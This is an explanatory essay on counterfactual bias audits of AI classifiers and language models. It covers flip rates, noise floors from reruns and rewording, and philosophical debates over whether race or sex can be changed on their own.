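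An auditor can look up the cut-offs for anaemia, but there is no such table for deciding when a remark about a group is an insult. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. Neither sentence insults anyone, so this difference is a fault. They also considered "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but not the second, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. If a developer requires equal scores for them, the classifier must either let the insult through or flag the harmless version.

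If a comment is harmless, replacing one group with another will usually leave it harmless, so its toxicity score should stay the same. If it is toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group, most replacements will remove the attack, and the score should fall. "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness" had no complete list of the asymmetric pairs, where the score should change after the edit, so it used a rule of thumb and tested comments that human raters had judged non-toxic separately from the toxic ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline's average score shift was 0.140 for short non-toxic comments and 0.241 for short toxic ones. Some of the larger shift was probably correct, and an auditor who pooled all the comments would have counted that part as bias.

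Garg and colleagues also trained a classifier to give nearly the same score whichever group a comment named. It missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the particular group mattered. None of the 20 comments that the new classifier got right and the baseline got wrong had one. Testing only non-toxic comments doesn't remove every such case. Garg and colleagues point out that a harmless mention of "black power" may become toxic when the swap turns it into "white power".

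Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to automate the choice of pairs. Their example is a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Changing "Mexicans" to "Hispanics" keeps it the same kind of hate speech, but with "women" it no longer makes sense as that kind of hate speech. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely each version of a sentence was, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as likely as the original. To test this method, they gave human annotators two possible swaps for each of 250 sentences and asked which one better preserved the original. The annotators agreed with GPT-2 about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

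That is weak agreement, and the annotators were the researchers themselves. The method also relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. This makes some sense for hate speech, which uses the same stereotypes, but it would be a bad way to choose pairs for a hiring audit. If GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to a sentence about a Black surgeon than to the same sentence about a White one, the rule would drop the edit from White to Black, which is one of the comparisons the auditor most needs.

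### When the task is to imitate a group

Sometimes the people who build a system want the attribute to affect the answer. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict which people would believe false or misleading claims. The real answers came from two datasets, with 318 and 409 participants. In the simplest version, a model received a claim and one fact about a participant, such as their sex or whether they had finished high school, and predicted whether that participant had judged the claim true. If people with more schooling are less likely to believe a claim, a model that gives the same prediction for everyone will be wrong about some of them.

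Borah and colleagues then swapped the group and counted how often the prediction flipped. They did this for ordinary claims and also for a set of claims on which both groups had given the same mix of answers. For those matched claims, the group is no help in predicting the answer, so the ideal flip rate is zero. These are the results for education:

| Model | Flip rate, ordinary claims | Flip rate, matched claims |
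|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 33.3% |

Llama-3-8B flipped on about a third of the claims whether or not education made a difference to what people believed. If it had learned something true about education, it should have flipped less on the matched claims, where education made no difference. The flips didn't make it more accurate either. In the larger dataset, its accuracy was 93.3% with no information about the participant and 91.7% with the demographic fact added. This looks a lot like stereotyping, although Borah and colleagues warn that flips alone can't prove it. The matched set for education also seems to have had only about 36 cases.

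Mistral-7B has the lowest flip rates in the table, but its accuracy on the same data was about 70%, much lower than Llama-3-8B's. It also mentioned education in all 36 of its answers to one set of matched claims. For instance, it explained that a person who had completed their education was less likely to believe a sensational claim, but it gave the same prediction for people who had not.

Matched claims would be useful in other audits too, because comparing the flip rate where the attribute should matter with the rate where it shouldn't is much more informative than either rate alone. But Borah and colleagues had hundreds of people's answers to identify the claims where the attribute should matter, and an auditor of a hiring model usually has nothing similar.

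### ICE-GUARD and the analyst from JP Morgan

Basu and Chakraborty applied the flip test to much more than protected attributes. Their framework, called ICE-GUARD, uses three kinds of edit:

- Demographic edits change names and other signs of identity.
- Authority edits change the source of a claim or credential, for example from a Harvard Medical School study to a community college study.
- Framing edits restate the same fact, for example from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

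They wrote 3,000 vignettes (short invented cases) with the help of a language model, 100 for each combination of ten decision areas and three kinds of edit. Each vignette ends with a fixed set of options, such as buy, hold or sell. They ran 11 models from eight families at settings that keep randomness low, and pooled the models to get these flip rates:

| Decision area | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
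|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| **Mean** | **2.2%** | **5.8%** | **5.0%** |

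Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing bias are two to three times as common as demographic bias, and that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics. Much of that difference comes from finance. Without finance, the means drop to 3.9% for authority and 3.3% for framing, compared with 1.9% for demographic edits.

So it matters whether the finance flips were mistakes. In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, a company has revenue of $285 million, a gross margin of 72% and growth of 28%. In one version, JP Morgan's top analyst for the sector rates the shares a strong buy, and in the other, a retail investor's blog gives the same rating. A model recommended buying in the first case and holding in the second. They count this as bias because the company's figures are identical.

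But the rating is also evidence, and its strength depends on who gave it. Suppose that half of all such shares do well. The analyst gives a strong buy to 60% of the shares that will do well and 40% of those that won't, while the blogger gives one to half of each group. The chance that the shares will do well is then 60% after the analyst's rating and still 50% after the blogger's. An investor who buys when the chance is at least 55% should buy in the first case and hold in the second, as the model did. If the analyst is in fact no better than the blogger, the flip is a mistake. We can't tell from the vignette whether that is so, because it depends on how well analysts predict share prices.

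The same doubt applies to the Harvard study, because a reader who can't see how researchers ran a study may reasonably use the institution as a rough guide to its quality. It also applies to hiring, where an authority edit can change a degree from MIT to one from a state university. Hiring and finance have the two highest authority rates in the table. A high rate there is poor evidence of bias, though the models may still have been wrong to flip.

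Framing edits are a clearer case because they change the wording but not the information. "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died" report the same outcome, so if a model recommends the operation under only one wording, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Basu and Chakraborty also used another language model to compare the explanations that came with 140 flips. In 80% of cases the explanation had changed along with the decision, which they took as a sign that the flips were more than noise. But a model's explanation would also change if it sensibly gave less weight to a blog than to an analyst, so this check can't distinguish bias from good judgement.

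#### Names against synonyms

The claim that names caused the flips in the demographic edits is weakly supported. Basu and Chakraborty ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "substantial" in place of "significant". The models changed their decisions in about 5% of these pairs, compared with 2.2% of the pairs in which a name changed. None of the ten demographic rates is above 5%, and the overall means for authority and framing edits are equal to or barely above it.

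The samples are too small to show that developers' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective, as Basu and Chakraborty infer, though they may be. Each model received only 300 of the 3,000 vignettes in this test, ten for each combination of area and edit, so a single flip changes a model's rate in one area by ten percentage points. Across all ten areas, a model's demographic rate still comes from only about 100 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had no demographic flips, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

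Even with the models pooled, each number in the table comes from about 110 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for demographic edits in insurance runs from 2.0% to 10.2%. The real uncertainty may be larger. For example, the 22.6% flip rate for authority in finance represents about 24 flips. If all 11 models saw the same ten vignettes, two unusual vignettes could account for 22 of them.

There is also some evidence that realistic cases produce more flips. Basu and Chakraborty made 300 more vignettes from real defendants' charges, ages and prior offences. GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5% of the 200 demographic pairs, compared with a pooled rate of 3.7% for 11 models on the invented criminal cases. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this makes their main figures conservative. That is hard to judge, because the comparison is between one model and a pooled rate, and the interval for the 7.5% (4.6%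 to 12.0%) includes the control rate. Still, the 200 pairs are twice as many as any model was given in the main demographic test, and the result is a good reason not to conclude from the 2.2% that the models are fair.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Sometimes an auditor can't change one attribute without changing another. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If we change only the employee's sex, the employee is a woman married to a man and keeps her job. If we also change the spouse's sex, the employee is a woman married to a woman and loses her job. The first edit also changes the employee's sexual orientation, while the second changes the spouse's sex instead. The auditor's choice between them depends on whether legal protection for sex should include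 sexual orientation.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, thinks race is like this nearly everywhere. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) gives the example of a researcher who tries to make two applicants, one White and one Black, equal in education by putting a high school diploma on both résumés. Segregation and neglect have left many American cities with worse schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may take the same diploma as a sign of a weaker education when the applicant is Black. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly White school on both résumés, but then the employer may make other assumptions about how a Black student got there. Naming a racially integrated school doesn't solve the problem if the city has hardly any. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present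 qualifications in a society where race affects what they mean. The haemoglobin result was a simple version of this problem, because the meaning of the number changed even though the number stayed the same.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a more general argument about the causal diagrams that many fairness researchers use. Their example is the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because more women applied to departments with few places per applicant. A causal diagram of this case has an arrow from sex to admission and a second path from sex to admission through the choice of department. To test whether admissions staff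 discriminated directly, a researcher keeps the department fixed and changes the sex.

This works only if sex remains the same thing when the researcher cuts its connection with the choice of department, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject it. In their view, the expectation that maths is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, not a separate effect of having a certain kind of body. They compare this with trying to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but these practices and beliefs make Catholicism the religion it is. Without them, it isn't clear what the researcher would be measuring the effect of.

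#### The reply about signals

The usual reply is that an audit changes what the decision-maker sees, not anybody's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers should treat the perception of race as the cause they are testing, so that nobody has to imagine what Jamal Washington's life would have been like had he been White. Garg and colleagues defend their method similarly, saying that they only replace words in a text and don't change people's identities.

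Weinberger gives the most careful version of this reply. The researcher changes a signal of the applicant's race, such as a name, from the value it would normally have for one race to the value it would normally have for another, and sees whether the outcome changes. The applicant's race stays the same. Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change the label and compare the bids. Authenticity involves more than the label, and Weinberger thinks race can likewise be a social category with a long history and still have effects that a change of name reveals.

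The test requires a signal that people recognise. Before their experiment on job applications, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about names. They dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately common among Black Americans but that respondents didn't associate with Black people.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race changes how people perceive everything else about them. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who is moving her lips and waving a stick, sometimes with warts and a pointed hat and sometimes without. The warts and hat change not only whether the woman looks like a witch but also what she seems to be doing. Some subjects see a witch casting a spell, and the others see a woman talking to herself and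 waving a branch. Experiments on race have found similar effects. In one they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Other studies have found that Black-sounding names lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records.

This creates a practical problem for anyone who designs an edited pair. Suppose a lending model rejects Jamal Washington because it infers from his name that he is poor. If the auditor states the same income in both versions, the flip may disappear because the model no longer has to infer it, but if the auditor leaves income out, the flip stays. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers often remove inferences like this one while claiming to measure the whole effect of perceived race, and that these choices depend on an unstated view about which inferences are unfair. They don't think tests of discrimination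 are impossible, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about race and fair treatment.

The reply about signals seems right but limited. An auditor can show, without any theory of race, that a name changed the decision, but can't conclude that everything relevant was the same just because the rest of the text was identical. Weinberger accepts part of this, since he says that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and moral questions. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and they still disagree mainly about how much the researcher has to settle before calling a difference discrimination.

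### From an irrelevant difference to an unfair one

A decision can depend on something irrelevant without being unfair to a group. If a model recommends surgery when the notes say that 95% of patients survived and advises against it when they say that 5% died, some patients will get worse care because of how a sentence was worded. That is a serious fault, but it isn't discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point about an employer who rejects applicants because he dislikes freckles, which is mean and irrational but not something societies pass constitutional amendments to prevent. She argues that race is different because of what people have made it mean, through slavery, segregation and other institutions, and that any explanation of why racial discrimination is wrong has to refer to this history.

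Her title comes from a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop clerk gives him a free newspaper. As a Black man, he would have had to pay. She accepts that changing his apparent race changed the outcome, but thinks we recognise this as discrimination only because we already know what being Black or White means in America.

People who agree that race changed a decision can still disagree about whether it was wrong. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions policy, the plaintiffs' expert described a male Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission. With everything else the same, the expert calculated, he would have had more than a 36% chance as a White applicant, more than 75% as a Hispanic applicant and more than 95% as an African American applicant. An audit of that process would have found a high flip rate. Supporters of affirmative action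 could accept every one of those numbers and deny that the policy was unfair, and its opponents could cite the same numbers as proof that it was. (The courts have since ended the policy.)

Weinberger agrees that this kind of comparison can't explain why discrimination is wrong. But he doubts that anyone can do without it, since an applicant who claims to have lost a job because of their race has a much weaker case if the employer would have treated them the same had they been of another race.

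## Flips that occur when the attribute is not changed

An auditor who sees a flip still has to rule out that the model would have changed its decision even if the attribute had stayed the same. Language models often give different answers to the same file. Their answers also change when the wording changes, even when the meaning doesn't. When developers retrain a model, the new version may be just as accurate but decide differently about many of the same people.

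### What reruns add to a flip rate

Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a given file has a probability of approval and not a fixed decision. If that probability is p, two independent runs disagree when the first approves and the second refuses, or the other way round. The chance of this is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, so

instability floor = 2p(1 − p).

The floor, which is the flip rate when the attribute is not changed, is zero for a file that the model always approves or always refuses. It is 18% for a file that the model approves 90% of the time, and it is highest, at 50%, for a file that the model approves half the time.

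Now let p₀ be the probability of approval before an edit and p₁ the probability after it. If the auditor runs each version once,

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀).

The average of the two versions' floors is p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁). Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is (p₁ − p₀)². So

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)².

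Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this formula for their medical audit, but it applies to any yes-or-no decision. Suppose an edit raises the probability of approval from 50% to 60%. The floors at these probabilities are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. Adding the squared effect, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point, gives an expected flip rate of 50%, the same as if the edit had no effect. Across 1,000 such applications, the edit produces about 100 extra approvals without changing the expected number of flips.

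The table gives a few more cases:

| Approval before edit | Approval after edit | Floor before | Floor after | Average floor | Squared effect | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 18% | 25% | 1% | 26% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 18% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 81% | 90.5% |

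A flip rate above zero need not show bias, because a model that ignores the attribute completely will still flip at its floor. Nor does a flip rate at the floor show that there is no bias. Large effects stand out, as in the last row, but squaring makes small ones nearly invisible. Telling a flip rate of 50% from one of 49% takes almost 10,000 pairs, even if the auditor somehow knows the floor exactly. (A paired test of direction, which compares the flips in a group's favour with those against it, can find a consistent ten-point effect with far fewer.)

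The auditor also needs the floor for both versions. In the third row, the edit raises the approval rate by ten points, but the flip rate of 26% is below the original version's floor of 32%. An auditor who reran only the original would see fewer flips than expected and might conclude that the edit had no effect. In the fourth row, the flip rate is ten points above the original's floor but only one point above the average of the two floors.

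The formula assumes that the two runs are independent, but an auditor can sometimes make them share the same random choices. A program usually generates these choices from a starting number called a seed, so the auditor can use the same seed for both versions. Suppose a model answers with a single word and approves whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of approval. If both versions get the same number, their decisions differ only when it falls between p₀ and p₁. The flip rate for the edit from 50% to 60% is then 10%, and the floor is zero. The benefit probably shrinks for longer answers, because the two texts soon diverge. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit that presents each case under eight patient identities, compares every identity with a White man on the same case and seed. It also reports how much the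 models' answers vary across repeated samples.

### Sixteen medical cases, ten times each

Bellibatlu and colleagues used FairMedAgent, the software they built for their audit, to measure how often a model's decisions flip when nothing is changed. They gave the model 16 invented patients, four from early drafts and twelve written to include clear, intermediate and borderline cases. For each patient, the model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, received fixed results, reassessed the patient, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions during this process. They ran each case ten times, keeping the patient's description and everything else the same.

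Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six decisions give 4,320 comparisons. On the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs disagreed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The floor varied a lot by decision:

- 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care
- 2.5% for prescribing any opioid
- 7.5% for referral
- 7.6% for rating the case as highly urgent
- 14.2% for hospital admission
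- 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances

A 10% flip rate would be far above the floor for intensive care but below it for admission. So comparing every decision with the overall figure of 8.7% would make decisions with a high floor look biased and could hide real effects on those with a low floor.

The high floor for controlled substances may be due to a vague question rather than randomness. The researchers gave the model no criteria for when caution was appropriate, so it may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. Excluding the controlled-substances decision, the overall floor is 6.8%.

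The model made the same decision in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. For the other 21, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The floor for a set of cases therefore depends heavily on how many borderline ones the auditor includes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the measurement on five more models, with these results:

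| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 | Floor after voting over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

The highest floor is more than nine times the lowest. Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are the two smallest models whose size is public, and they are at opposite ends of the table, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size. The noisiest decision was controlled-substance caution for three models, urgency for two and referral for one.

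These figures shouldn't be used as standard values for other audits. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and 16 are too few to settle the result. The main model's floor was 3.9% when calculated from 4 cases, 6.2% from 8, 9.4% from 12 and 8.7% from all 16. Estimates for single decisions are much less certain, with an interval of 6.4% to 29.6% for controlled-substance caution. The researchers reached the two Claude models through software that did not let them see or set the sampling options, so the differences between models may partly come from different default settings. They also could not independently confirm which models had answered.

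#### A near miss in the pilot

An earlier trial by the same researchers shows how easily rerun noise can be mistaken for bias. They used four patients, changed the description in five ways, and ran each version once. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions (25%), but repeating the original description word for word changed 5 of 24.

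The repeat was also flawed because the two versions, which were meant to be identical, differed at one step. The model had declined one of the original prescribing requests, and the researchers had resent it with an added explanation that the cases were invented. Some of the five changes may have come from this extra wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from the trial.

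#### Stable averages

A model's average results can stay steady while many individual decisions change. Suppose it approves each of 1,000 files with a probability of 50%. Each run will approve about 500, usually within 30 or so, but two runs will disagree on roughly 500 files. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about a study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 100 emergency cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. That result is weak evidence of how often the decision for a particular patient changed.

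Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured the noise in averages. They asked models to choose between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save, and recorded how often each group was chosen. When they repeated all the questions, these shares changed by only 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. Adding a short cue, such as a remark that the user would be happy if the model favoured one group, changed them by 12 to 18 points. This is good evidence that the cues mattered. But an auditor who reports flip rates can't use the 1.1 to 2.5 points as a noise floor, because they measure changes in shares, while a flip rate counts changes in individual decisions.

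### Temperature and voting

One remedy is to switch off the randomness by setting the language model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how often the model chooses a word other than the most probable one. At 0 it always chooses the most probable word, so in principle the same file always gets the same answer.

Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the floor on three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and reduced it by 89% on the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. It did not fully eliminate the floor on gpt-oss-20b, which they ran through the cloud provider Groq. At temperature 0, its answers still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3%. On the cases that they could compare, the floor at temperature 1 was 10.0%.

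Temperature affects only how the model picks a word from its probabilities, and the probabilities themselves can vary slightly between identical requests. Servers process requests from many users together, and the mix can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, even at temperature zero. Engineers have built software that avoids the problem, but it runs more slowly, and an auditor usually can't choose what software a provider uses.

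Temperature 0 also changes the system under test. Suppose an edit moves the probability of approval from 49% to 51%. At temperature 0 the decision flips every time, although the edit would make almost no difference with random sampling. If another edit moves the probability from 55% to 95%, the decision never flips at temperature 0, but with random sampling approvals rise by 40 per 100 applicants. An auditor who wants to know how a deployed system treats people should test it at its actual settings, even if the results are noisy.

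Running each file several times and taking the majority decision also reduces the floor. With five runs, this lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). On the four local models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

Voting removes less noise than one might expect because it works badly on the cases that produce most of the noise. If the model approves a file 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each disagree less than 2% of the time. If it approves the file 60% of the time, the figures are 48% and 43%, and at 50% voting does not reduce disagreement, however many runs are used.

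Voting also changes the size of the effect. An edit that raises approval from 50% to 60% on single runs raises the majority's approval from 50% to 68%. But an edit that raises approval from 5% to 15% raises the majority's only from about 0.1% to 2.7%, which hides most of the effect. Voting makes sense when the deployed system also votes. If it doesn't, repeated runs are more useful for estimating each version's probability of approval, so that the auditor can compare p₀ and p₁ directly.

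### Rewording the same case

Even without randomness, a flip may be caused by the change in wording rather than by the attribute. This was the problem with the ICE-GUARD audit, where trivial wording changes flipped more decisions than name changes did.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares flips caused by changing a patient's sex with flips caused by rewording alone. It uses 919 medical exam questions, chosen so that the patient's sex had no bearing on the diagnosis. When the researchers swapped every word that indicated sex, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead had another language model reword one sentence in each original question, leaving the patient's sex unchanged, the small model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a larger model the rates were 7.4% and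 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

For a fair comparison, the rewording has to change about as much text as the attribute edit. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues reworded between 5% and 60% of the text of medical cases. As the share grew, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could manage at home and from 5% to 13% on whether they should visit a clinic. An auditor who compares a one-word name swap with a completely rewritten file will therefore underestimate the effect of the name.

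Measuring rerun noise is not enough to deal with this problem. Yang and colleagues tested four edits to 100 medical cases: swapping the patient's sex, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding exclamations and other colourful language. They tested each edit on three treatment questions and two models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit changed the model's answers by more than rerun noise would explain. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of rewording the case. Neither edit to the patient's sex had a significantly larger effect than rewording on any question.

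They also reused the 70 questions that Tamkin and colleagues had asked Claude 2.0. On two Llama models, changing the person's race, sex or age produced shifts that looked similar to those in the original study, and the largest would have raised a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 73%. The shift was not significantly larger than the effect of rewording in any of the 14 comparisons. This doesn't overturn the original result, which was about a different model.

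These results do not show that the models are unbiased. The samples are small, and the correction for running many tests makes it harder for any one result to reach statistical significance. Rewording a medical case may also change its meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline flip rate and hide real effects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but they did check that their method can detect a known effect by asking the models whether the patient was male. In that check, swapping the patient's sex flipped 87% of answers on one model and 96% on the other.

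If swapping a patient's sex flips 15% of diagnoses and rewording flips 14%, the model isn't especially sensitive to sex, but a man and a woman with the same symptoms may still get different diagnoses. The patient who gets the wrong one is just as badly off even if rewording could have caused the same error. The comparison with rewording is most useful for finding the cause of the flips. If the two rates are about equal, a developer should probably work on the model's sensitivity to wording in general. Equal rates could still hide a bias, though, if rewording flips decisions in both directions and changing the patient's sex flips them mostly in one.

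#### How rewording compares with rerunning

Rewording often causes more flips than rerunning, but how many more depends on the model. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right inputs. The design separates the effects of rerunning and rewording well, although the tasks are not decisions about people. They ran every task ten times at temperature 0, and only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks switched between right and wrong. They also tried four trivial changes to the request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a sentence telling the model to use the functions provided.

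Their published figures allow a comparison of how often two runs gave different results on the same task:

| Model | Two runs of the same wording | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.2% | 3.5% |

Rewording caused many more flips than rerunning for one model, about three times as many for another, and no more for the third. Chen and colleagues report that rewording noise was 11 to 58 times as large as rerun noise, but their ratio compares the spread of single-task results across wordings with the spread of the overall score across reruns. A score averaged over 150 tasks varies much less than a result on one task, so the ratio is 11 even for Llama 3.3 70B, where rewording and rerunning have equal flip rates.

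As with the reruns, changing the wording hardly affected the overall scores but somewhat changed which tasks the model got right. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 71% to 73% of the tasks right with every version. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, likewise found that changing the order of the options altered a closed model's answers about as often as asking the same question again. Auditors can't assume that one kind of noise will always be larger, so they need to measure both.

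#### Noise that favours one answer

Harmless changes can push decisions more in one direction than the other. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' writing. Each item named two people and asked a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of them lacked stamina. The judge read a response and decided whether it pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then altered 3,822 responses by adding typing errors, using informal spelling or removing punctuation, and asked the judge again.

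At a noise level the researchers considered realistic, between 0.7% and 12.3% of judgments changed, depending on the judge and the type of noise. Three of the four judges always chose the most probable answer, so their changes came from the altered text and not from random sampling. Missing punctuation changed the fewest judgments, and a mixture of errors changed the most. Llama 3.1 8B was the least reliable judge, and Gemma 4 12B was the most.

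Judges were much more likely to move from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse, by as much as 120 to 1. Ryu and colleagues suggest that judges need the whole context to recognise a neutral response, while a single phrase that survives the corruption can be enough to make the response seem to take a side. They did not check that every corrupted text kept its meaning, and some of the more heavily corrupted text is hard even for people to read.

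An audit that uses dialect as a signal of race can mistake a model's reaction to spelling for a reaction to race. A model that penalizes any unusual spelling would treat an application worse once the auditor had rewritten it in African American Vernacular English. The applicant would still suffer for how they write, but to attribute this to race, the auditor would need a control version with equally unusual spelling that doesn't suggest any racial group.

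### Retraining an equally accurate model

Conventional classifiers usually give the same score to the same file every time, so their rerun floor is zero and any flip in an edited pair must come from the edit. But the developer could have trained many other classifiers on the same data, and one of them might have been just as accurate while making different decisions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of models with nearly the best accuracy a Rashomon set.

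Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how many decisions vary within such a set. They started from an estimate of the most accurate possible model and considered every set of decisions whose expected accuracy was at most two percentage points lower. On average, these alternatives changed 12% of the decisions in German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 7% in Adult, an income dataset, and 5% in a dataset of health records.

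A two-point loss of accuracy can allow that many flips because, for borderline people, either decision is nearly as likely to be wrong as the other. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. Approving the loan is right 60% of the time and refusing it is right 40% of the time, so refusing lowers the expected accuracy for that applicant by 20 points. If a model does this to one in ten of all applicants, its overall accuracy falls by only two points. If the applicants had a 55% chance of repaying, the model could flip the decisions for one in five and lose the same two points.

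For large datasets, Dai and colleagues proved that the chance of a flip from the best model's decision is

flip chance = 1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|)),

where p is the person's true probability of a good outcome, and C depends on the dataset and on how much accuracy the developer is willing to lose. Someone at p = 0.5 has an even chance of a flip, and the chance falls as p moves towards 0 or 1. When the alternatives could lose at most 0.1 points of accuracy on German Credit, only applicants with probabilities between about 0.4 and 0.6 had a real chance of a different decision. When they could lose two points, so did many applicants with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

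The 12% measures disagreement with the best model. Two models picked at random from the set would disagree more often, for the same reason that two noisy runs do. If q is the chance that a random model's decision about a person differs from the best model's, two random models disagree about that person with probability 2q(1 − q). With an average q of 12%, they would disagree on between 12% and 21% of applicants.

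Dai and colleagues' figures are probably higher than a bank would see in practice, because they counted every conceivable combination of decisions, including ones that no normal training method would produce, such as treating two almost identical applicants in opposite ways. But ordinary training produces the same kind of disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites earlier work in which small neural networks with different random starting values reached different solutions with about the same error rate. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) adds that the training data are themselves a sample. If a developer had collected a different sample and followed the same procedure, some people would have received different predictions.

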